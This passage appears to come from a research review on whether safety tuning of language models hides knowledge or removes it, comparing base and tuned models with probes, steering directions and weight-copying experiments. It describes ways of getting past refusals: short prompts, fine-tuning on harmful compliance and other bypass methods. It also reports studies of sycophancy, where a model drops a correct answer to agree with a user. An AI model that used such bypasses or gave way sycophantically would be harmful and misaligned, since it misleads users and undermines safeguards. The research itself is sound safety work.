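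They also found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. Accuracy was roughly proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its accuracy. So a few examples are not enough for mathematics. But the main claim of the hypothesis could still be true if the extra examples made the model use an existing ability more reliably.

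Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked a second question that required using the answer, such as who that artist's father is. They did the same with a copy of the model they had first trained on multi-step questions.

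| Model | Direct question, before and after | Second question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Model trained on multi-step questions | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. But the copy trained in reasoning was already ahead before it saw the events, and it then gained about as much as the base model (49 and 28 points, against 57 and 25). The results better support the claim that post-training can add facts at all, which the strictest version of the hypothesis rules out.

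The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* also calls the hypothesis wrong, because post-training changes far more than style. But it still describes post-training mainly as extracting and amplifying behaviour latent in the base model. The two sides therefore agree on much, and part of their dispute is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean.

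### Measuring an adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a quantity. They ask how long a computer program has to be to make a given model perform a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) for which score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ

- T is the task. It consists of the possible inputs, how likely each is, the possible outputs and a rule for scoring them. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and a correct answer scores 1.
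- δ is the score to reach, such as 0.9.
- θ stands for the model's weights. The program can use them, and they don't count towards its length.
- P is a program, P_θ is the same program with access to the weights, and len(P) is its length in bits.
- score_T(P_θ) is the program's average score on the task.

Without a model, the program has to contain everything the task requires, and its minimum length is C(T_δ). The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is how much information the model contains about the task. Suppose the task is to give the right phone number for each of 10,000 people. A random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so a program without a model needs at least 42 kilobytes for the numbers alone. If a model has memorised them, a program of perhaps 100 bytes that puts the question in the right form may be enough.

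Researchers can only find upper limits for C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The length of any program that reaches that score is an upper limit. To prove that no shorter program works, they would have to rule out every one, and no general method can do this because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways:

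- *Data*: the program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- *Parameters*: the program contains a relatively small set of extra weights and attaches them to the model.
- *Prompts*: the program contains instructions or worked examples and puts them in front of every question. The model's weights stay the same.

The first and third methods use the model to compress their text. A token that the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the length. The length also excludes standard software libraries and the work of finding the program.

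### Access and possession

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A 545-byte program raised the score of the largest, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of an image, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little more improvement. For translation from English to French, a 499-byte program raised the score of OLMo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Prompts generally worked best at the shortest program lengths, training data at medium lengths and extra weights at the longest.

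These results are good evidence that the base models already had much of the skill. The test problems were new, so the programs could not contain their answers. No program got OLMo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K when starting from random weights, compared with 67.6% when starting from the pretrained weights. In this framework, a high score with a short program suggests that the model has an ability, and the length of the program measures how hard the ability is to access.

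The argument is weaker for facts. A 151-kilobyte program is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but it has room for about 36,000 random phone numbers, so it could supply the answers to a factual test itself instead of drawing them out of the model.

Base models generally needed longer programs than post-trained ones to reach their best scores. OLMo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes for IFEval, a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed about 6.2 gigabytes for GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to access.

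The 6.2 gigabytes are probably far more than necessary. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take 6 gigabytes, so that program apparently contains a full set of replacement weights. A program that stored the training examples and repeated the training should produce the same weights, and the largest dataset in the study is only about 4 megabytes.

The effect of post-training is also hard to separate from practice on the test tasks. The developers of both models included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why short programs were enough. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, so either it added some ability or the search missed better programs for the base model.

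The definition does not specify how short a program must be, or how high its score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. It is therefore compatible with the critics' finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, because a moderate score may take very little information and a high one much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they know of no principled threshold, so the hypothesis in this form is a matter of degree.

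### Changing only the choice of tokens

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by which part of the network changes. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers left all the layers of the base model unchanged and added a trainable matrix ΔW at this final step:

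scores = (W + ΔW)h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's token probabilities match the finished chat model's as closely as possible. They call whatever the altered base model can reproduce this way *superficial knowledge*. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows.

| Test | Base model | Base model with ΔW | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output (Toxigen, lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
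| Harmful output (AdvBench, lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Maths word problems (GSM) | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |

The change removed all measured toxicity and harmful output but closed only 53% of the gap in mathematics. With the 13-billion-weight version, it again removed both, and it closed 62% of the gap in mathematics and 67% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers.

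The base model's layers did not change, so whatever they stored about harmful subjects was still there when the harm score reached zero. The experiment is therefore a clear case of suppression. It also suggests that the base model's hidden states already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, since ΔW had to work from those states.

The chat model's own safety tuning was not necessarily equally shallow, because Meta trained the whole network and may have changed the inner layers as well. Researchers can check this by comparing the hidden states of the base and chat models. Most of the difference in token probabilities between the two models was in roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, and ΔW reproduced nearly all of the difference there. Changing the opening is often enough to produce a refusal, but not to get a sum right, because the answer comes at the end.

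In one of the paper's examples, the base model altered with ΔW was asked for the total price of some pastries. It set out the steps like the chat model and correctly calculated subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment also involves deeper abilities, which a change at the output can't provide.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to this definition of superficial. When they applied the method to OLMo 3 7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than their own. A short prompt can also greatly improve a model's performance at mathematics without changing any weights. The base model may therefore have had the ability even if ΔW fails to close the gap.

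### Learning how to reason and learning when

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to find out what such *thinking models* have learned by rebuilding their performance from the base models. They used nine pairs of base and thinking models and combined each pair in three steps:

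1. Have the thinking model solve problems, and use a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. A category might be checking a result or setting an intermediate goal.
2. For each category, train a direction in the base model's hidden states that makes the base model write that kind of sentence.
3. On a new problem, let the base model write. Wherever the thinking model would choose a different next token, use the thinking model's hidden state to identify the category, and add the matching direction to the base model's hidden state.

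They then calculated how much of the gap in accuracy this hybrid closed:

gap closed = (hybrid − base) / (thinking model − base)

The base model in each row of the following table is Qwen2.5 32B. Small differences in its score come from separate runs. *Distillation* here means fine-tuning a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The problems in MATH500 are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Thinking model and its training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap closed |
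|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill (distillation) | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill (distillation) | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Averaged over three tests and four model sizes, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure seems to include a model trained by both methods, because the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones.

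The directions matter. When the researchers replaced them with random ones in two of the hybrids, accuracy fell below that of the base model. When they used the right directions but chose among them at random, the hybrids closed only 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, they intervened on only about 5–12% of tokens, so the interventions are unlikely to have determined whole answers.

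But the hybrid needs the finished thinking model, which processes the same problem and marks every point where the base model would choose differently. That gives the base model more help than a general sense of when to check a result. A stricter test would use only the base model's hidden states to choose the category and the moment. The thinking models may also have learned new skills, since on MATH500 the hybrids closed only 50–60% of the gap for the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues concede that their directions may have failed to capture abilities that the base model had.

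### Whether reinforcement learning creates skills

Another approach is to give the base model more attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, of 0.92. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 to 0.6, pass@256 only rises to almost 1. A large gain at k = 1 that disappears at large k therefore suggests that training made solutions the base model could already produce more likely.

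*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found an even stronger pattern. Models trained by reinforcement learning had higher pass@k scores when k was small, but their base models overtook them when k was large. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' result. However, a high pass@k can include lucky guesses, especially when the answer is a small whole number.

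Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on the other side, because the researchers know which skills a model has had the chance to learn. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gave two fine-tuned models the same reinforcement learning and compared each with its earlier version, using up to 512 attempts per problem. The model that had learned only the component skills stayed ahead of its earlier version even when both had many attempts. When the model had already trained on the combined task, its earlier version caught up by 32 attempts.

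Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 8 becomes 1. Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught small models both operations separately, gave some of them examples of combined problems, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions.

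| Model and earlier training | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, separate operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.180 → 0.482 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.893 → 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, separate operations only | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0.500 |

All these models carried out the single operations almost perfectly before reinforcement learning. Qwen3 still did not learn to combine them until it had seen some combined examples, because it never produced a correct solution to reward. Gemma, which seems to have acquired the skill from nothing, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, according to the training logs. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. Whether the rise from that rate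 to nearly one in two counts as creating a skill depends on how rare successes can be and still count as an existing ability.

Qu argues that the effect of post-training depends on what the model could do beforehand. If it already produces complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, it may learn a new combination, as long as it sometimes succeeds. If it lacks a component, reinforcement learning is usually not enough without other training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly attributes new capabilities to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information, which can bring previously unreachable solutions within reach.

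These controlled experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create skills. They are weaker evidence about how often it does so in practice, because Qu's models had fewer than 2 billion weights and the tasks were artificial. Qu's results also show that a test can easily miss a skill. The models that had seen the adding operation only in combined problems almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

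### Why a small change can hide knowledge or destroy it

Even if post-training adds little information, safety tuning could still have destroyed a lot, because the information needed to describe a change doesn't limit how much the change removes. For example, a command to delete a file is equally short whether the file is small or very large.

Suppose a model has memorised the 10,000 phone numbers. One short program suppresses this knowledge by training the model to refuse requests for phone numbers. Another destroys it by setting the weights that store the numbers to zero. Both programs may add very little information. After suppression, a 100-byte prompt may be enough to get the numbers back, but after destruction, any program that restores them needs about 42 kilobytes, as it would for a model that had never seen the list.

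Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly lower test scores. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), fine-tuning on one collection of tasks cut Llama 13B's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tests, from 36.9 to 2.8. The paper describes this as forgetting, but many BBH tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model that couldn't reason at all could still score well above 2.8 by guessing. The fine-tuned model may have stopped giving answers in the form the test expected, in which case it could have kept some of its ability.

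Researchers can use task complexity to investigate such losses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much easier a model's published weights make a dangerous task. Researchers could also compare the lengths of the programs needed before and after safety tuning. If a program too short to contain the answers restores them, the knowledge was still in the model. Like relearning tests, this works best with arbitrary facts. Failing to find such a program is weaker evidence that the knowledge was destroyed, because there may be a short one that nobody has tried.

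## Internal comparisons of models before and after safety tuning

Researchers can also look for lost knowledge by running a base model and the assistant made from it on the same text and comparing their hidden states. If tuning has only suppressed a fact, the assistant's hidden states should still contain it in much the same form as the base model's.

### An early case: toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference training makes a model less abusive. They used GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model that often continues provocative text with swearing. They trained a probe that separated toxic internet comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched the feed-forward layers for values (lists of numbers that a layer adds to the hidden state) pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. The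 closest matches made swear words and insults more probable.

The researchers then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. For each pair, training lowers

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the model's probability of giving the non-toxic continuation, divided by the original model's probability of giving it. N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. σ is the function that turns a probe's total into a probability, and β is a constant. Before training, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the non-toxic continuation and halving that of the toxic one lowers the loss to 0.22.

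The average toxicity score of the model's output fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. The *cosine similarity* between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 for every part of the network, including the toxic values. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Small changes throughout the network had shifted the hidden states so that they activated the toxic values less. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they were able to restore the behaviour.

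*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found this account incomplete. Its main test set the activity of the toxic values in pre-DPO models to its post-DPO level. That change alone produced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction comes from elsewhere in the network. This result corrects the explanation of how DPO works, but it doesn't suggest that the toxic values disappeared.

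### Maps of where facts matter

A tendency to swear is closer to a style than to a piece of knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for facts. The study used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and two tuned versions of each. One tuned version was the developer's finished assistant, called Instruct, and the other had only supervised fine-tuning.

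They used causal tracing, which copies hidden states from a true sentence into a false one and records how far the answer moves towards "true". The sentences stated which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. For each model, they averaged the effects over all the true-false sentence pairs in a set to get a map with one entry for every token position and layer. They could then compare this map with the base model's.

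The maps were very similar. For Llama, the correlations between base and tuned models ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 over seven sets of statements. For Mistral, they ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, except on negated translations, such as "The Spanish word 'edad' does not mean 'clock'", where the correlation was −0.08. The fine-tuned Mistral model gave "true" an average probability of 78% even when these statements were false, so copying almost any hidden state produced the answer "true" and the map was meaningless.

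However, one step in the calculation can raise the correlations. Du and colleagues divided the range of values in each map into 20 equal bins. They set everything in the lower ten bins to zero and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. An invented map with six entries shows what this can do:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Entry 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
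| Tuned model | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Either model after the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The original values have a correlation of 0.65, but after the step the correlation is 1. The two models differ on all the weaker entries, and the step removes these differences from the comparison.

Some of the agreement is also guaranteed, because in any model copying before the city's name has no effect, and copying at the last token after the last layer transfers the whole answer. A comparison with an unrelated model of the same depth would show how much of the correlation comes from these guaranteed matches. Individual entries can also differ widely even when the correlation is high. On statements that one number is smaller than another, the correlation for Llama's Instruct model was 0.98, yet at least one entry for the numbers themselves differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

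The maps are therefore good evidence that the same few positions and layers matter most before and after tuning, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed. Tracing is also a poor guide to where a fact is stored.

### Copying hidden states between the two models

Du and colleagues also copied hidden states from one model into the other. When they put the base model's state for a true statement into the tuned model, the tuned model's answer nearly always moved towards "true", as it would with a state of its own. Copying states from the tuned model into the base model often failed to have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the old representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning adds new ones which the base model can't use.

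Copying a state from the base model into the tuned model could succeed even if the tuned model had lost the fact. By the middle layers, the base model may already have retrieved that Lyon is in France, and the copied state would then contain the answer. The tuned model can distinguish true statements from false ones without the base model's help, which shows that it still has the fact. The copying experiment also shows that its later layers still read facts in the base model's format.

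The larger limitation is that the study tested only facts that no assistant refuses to give, such as which country Lyon is in. To check whether these facts were unrepresentative in one respect, the researchers also tested statements from the fine-tuning data and found correlations of at least 0.997. But those statements were harmless too, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The study shows that post-training as a whole leaves ordinary facts largely intact, but not what safety tuning does to the facts it teaches a model to withhold.

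### A direction for truth

Du and colleagues also calculated a direction for truth separately in each model. The directions were very similar in the base and tuned models. They then used the base model's direction as a probe on the hidden states of Llama's Instruct model. For each row of the table, they calculated the probe from the other five sets of statements, so it could not rely on the topic.

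| Statements about | Accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe | Accuracy of the base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did better on three sets and worse on three. Adding the direction to the hidden states also pushed the model's answers from "false" to "true", and subtracting it did the reverse. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction scored 0.90 on cities and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete certainty in the opposite answer.

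This stability has limits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for truth also recognises *sycophantic* answers, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated the questions with an introduction from a user who claimed to be an expert and gave a preferred answer. They counted a reply as a sycophantic lie if the model switched to that answer.

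Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version (0.5 is chance). A probe trained directly on sycophantic answers did very well in the chat model, so its hidden states still carried the information, but post-training had moved it away from the direction for ordinary truth. A researcher who used only the standard truth probe could wrongly conclude that tuning had erased the model's knowledge that its answer was wrong.

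*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, while every post-trained model gave way more often than its base. Post-training can therefore make models fail to express what they know, even when they don't refuse to answer. When the user's view was part of the original question, however, models changed their answers less often after tuning.

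Tuning can also hide such a tendency again. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the update from Llama 3.1 70B to version 3.3 cut sycophantic behaviour about tenfold. The small set of attention heads behind that behaviour was still there, and interfering with it had an even larger effect than before. As with toxic language, the behaviour changed much more than the mechanism behind it.

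### A direction for refusal

Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal than for truth. They found a candidate refusal direction in each model by comparing 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones. If the direction is right, adding it to the model's hidden states should make the model refuse harmless requests, so they tested this on 100 new harmless requests.

| Direction added to Llama's Instruct model | Harmless requests refused |
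|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Its own | 100% |
| From the fine-tuned version | 98% |
| From the base model | 8% |

The base model's direction also had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the result depends on the tuned model. The base direction made the supervised fine-tuned version refuse 85% of harmless requests, and it raised the base model's own refusals from 1% to 59%.

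The base model's direction may also not represent refusal. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its hidden states for the two groups may have differed mainly because one group of requests was harmful, not because the model was about to refuse them. The comparison would then be between a direction for harm in one model and a direction for refusal in the other.

### Telling harm from refusal

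In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The two are hard to tell apart in a safety-tuned model because it usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. The informative cases are those where it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

They examined two positions in the text. One is the last token of the user's request. The other comes slightly later, at the end of the fixed tokens that mark the close of the user's turn, just before the model starts its reply. At each position, they calculated the average hidden state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored any other hidden state h by

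s = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

where cos is the cosine similarity. If h has a similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.5 to the second, s is 0.3 and the request falls on the harmful side.

In all three models tested (two versions of Llama and one of Qwen), harmful requests that the model complied with mostly fell on the harmful side at the end of the request, but on the side of accepted requests at the later position. Harmless requests that the model refused moved from the harmless side to the side of refused requests.

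The pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses it, so Zhao and colleagues changed the hidden states. They took one direction from each position, and either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusals alone can't show whether the two directions do different things, so the researchers followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

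A harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom, now separates two explanations. If a direction makes the model classify the request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more inclined to refuse, the answer should stay at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. The general pattern was as follows:

| Direction added | Reply to a harmless request | Answer on whether it could cause harm |
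|---|---|---|
| None | Help | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Often a refusal | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refusal | Usually "No" |

Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is evidence against the objection that the harmfulness direction simply makes the word "Certainly" more likely. The results therefore support the view that the model first classifies a request and that a partly separate process determines how it responds.

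That distinction matters for deciding between suppression and overwriting, because it means training can change whether a model complies with a request without changing whether it judges the request harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. Because this fine-tuning taught compliance rather than refusal, the result doesn't prove that safety tuning works the same way. All three models had also been safety-tuned before the study, so researchers would need to test a base model to show where the harmfulness classification came from. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that it comes at least partly from pretraining.

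The separation isn't complete either. Zhao and colleagues examined requests that had got past the models' refusals. The harmfulness score stayed high for some of these requests but fell on the harmless side for others, which the models may not have represented as harmful at all.

### Answers that a model refuses to give

Recognising that a request is harmful is different from knowing the answer to it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, looked for the answers themselves. They used two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B-Chat, and asked for numbers that these models usually decline to give, such as the average IQ of people in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Their method had three steps:

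1. Bypass the refusal and record the number that the tuned model gives.
2. Give the model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and save the hidden state of the last token.
3. Train a probe to predict the number from the hidden state, and test it on names that it has not seen.

A probe of this kind outputs a number and not a probability. To keep it from merely memorising its training examples, Shrivastava and Holtzman chose the coefficients w that minimise

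(sum of squared errors) + λ · (sum of squared coefficients)

The larger the constant λ, the more the second term discourages extreme coefficients.

For the average IQ of countries, predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the answers in all three models. For occupations, the larger Gemma model reached about 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some, while the two smaller models did worse. These figures somewhat overstate performance because each comes from the best-performing layer.

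In the second experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the base models' answers from their hidden states. The base models gave these answers without any need to bypass a refusal. The researchers then applied the probes, unchanged, to the tuned models. On many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the tuned models' answers about as well as probes trained on the tuned models themselves. If tuning had overwritten the associations or stored them in a very different form, the transfer should have failed.

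It failed on many questions about political figures and invented people. In many of those cases, the tuned model's own probe had also done badly, so there may have been nothing to transfer. An invented person has no real income or IQ, so a model can only guess them from associations with the name.

### Beliefs, truths and guesses

The probes predict what a model says, whether or not it is true. Shrivastava and Holtzman don't endorse any of the numbers, and many of them, such as the average IQ of an occupation, have no reliable true value. The study therefore measures associations, including prejudiced ones, rather than strictly factual knowledge. It can still help answer the question of suppression, because a model can retain false beliefs through tuning as well as true ones. But it can't show whether tuned models keep accurate answers to dangerous questions.

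A second doubt is whether the tuned model has stored the refused answer at all. The hidden state for a country probably reflects the country's wealth, which no assistant refuses to discuss. If a model bases its IQ estimate mainly on wealth, a probe can predict that estimate from wealth alone. The association that survived tuning would then be harmless, and the model would produce the refused answer from it only when forced to reply.

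Consistent with this possibility, the study's probes usually did better on hidden states from the prompts that bypassed the refusal than on those from the neutral sentence. With one of the two bypassing methods, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. Shrivastava and Holtzman say that models may be making up some of the information in response to the prompt. It would be useful to train a probe on a related quantity that models don't refuse to give, such as income per person, and see how well it predicts the refused answers.

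They also tested whether the associations appear when a model makes comparisons. They sampled up to 15,000 pairs of names in each category and asked the tuned models which of the two had more of some quantity, again bypassing refusals. From the choices, they calculated a score for each name with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Suppose the question is which occupation has a higher share of women. If nurses score 2 and plumbers 0, the model should choose nurses in about 88% of comparisons. The scores that best explain all the choices give a ranking, even though no single answer contains one.

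The larger Gemma model's rankings of occupations by share of women and by IQ agreed well with the probe's predictions, with rank correlations above 0.7. The paper takes this as a sign that the model actively uses the information the probes find, but the evidence is indirect. A general impression of each occupation could produce both the rankings and the probe's predictions, and the researchers did not change the hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the comparisons changed. They also had to bypass refusals to get the comparisons. Any effect of the associations on replies to ordinary users, such as career advice, remains untested.

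Despite these doubts, the study is useful because, unlike Du and colleagues', it covers questions that tuned models refuse. It finds that much of what predicts the answers in a base model still predicts them after tuning.

### Where refusal is located

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a search for the weights responsible for refusal. The researchers used two pairs of models, each with one safety-tuned model and one untuned model of the same architecture. They copied parts of the tuned model into the untuned one and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. Their larger test used a DeepSeek reasoning model and 100 harmful requests that only its safety-tuned version refused.

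| Weights copied from the safety-tuned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| The best four feed-forward layers | 13 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| All but four of the feed-forward layers | 64 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

The harmless requests were ones the safety-tuned version was known to refuse wrongly, so the last column doesn't give the rate for ordinary requests. Zong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights are responsible for most of the refusal behaviour. Part of the difference may arise because the feed-forward part of these networks has several times as many weights as the attention part.

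They also conclude that refusal is concentrated in a block of four layers about a third of the way through the network. The evidence for this is weaker. That block produced 13 refusals and the next-best block produced 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second pair of models, based on Llama, the same block never produced more than two refusals out of 30. The effects of the layers don't simply add up either, since the hybrid with every feed-forward layer refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the one that lacked four of them.

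The location also seems to depend on how developers train a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods on each. The first was supervised fine-tuning on plain examples, the second used examples that explained why a request was safe or harmful before answering it, and the third was a form of preference training.

For all three base models, each training method produced a different refusal direction, and all of these differed from the base model's. Training on written reasons produced the most distinctive direction. In Llama, attention had the largest effect on refusal after plain fine-tuning, but feed-forward layers mattered more after training on reasons. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the largest effect after every method. Zong and colleagues' finding about feed-forward weights may therefore hold for only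 some combinations of model and training method.

The comparison of methods is imperfectly controlled because preference training used 11,179 prompts and the other two methods used 20,000. Refusals also varied a little between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one model twice under the same conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refusal to compliance. This variation could explain small differences between methods, but the separation of the directions appeared in every base model.

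These results show that the same base model can acquire several different refusal directions, so the change in refusal direction that Du and colleagues found is not one fixed effect of post-training. This variation makes sense if refusal is a new response that training can add to the network in more than one way, but it would be surprising if refusal depended on removing particular knowledge.

### Facts and associations, but hardly any skills

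Most of these comparisons measured factual or conceptual knowledge, or behaviour that is not knowledge at all.

| Study | What it measured | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Cities, translations and other plain facts | Factual knowledge |
| Du and colleagues | Which of two numbers is larger | Conceptual knowledge or a very simple skill |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Numbers a model associates with countries and occupations | Associations, true or false |
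| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a request is harmful | Conceptual knowledge |
| Ying and colleagues | Whether a statement or answer is true | Factual and conceptual knowledge |
| Lee and colleagues | Toxic language | A style of output |
| Zong and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal | A response to requests |

The strongest evidence is for factual knowledge, although the facts tested are ones that nobody wants to suppress. The evidence for material that models refuse to provide concerns associations expressed as single numbers. The concept of harm remained after models were trained to comply, which suggests that a concept can persist while the behaviour based on it changes.

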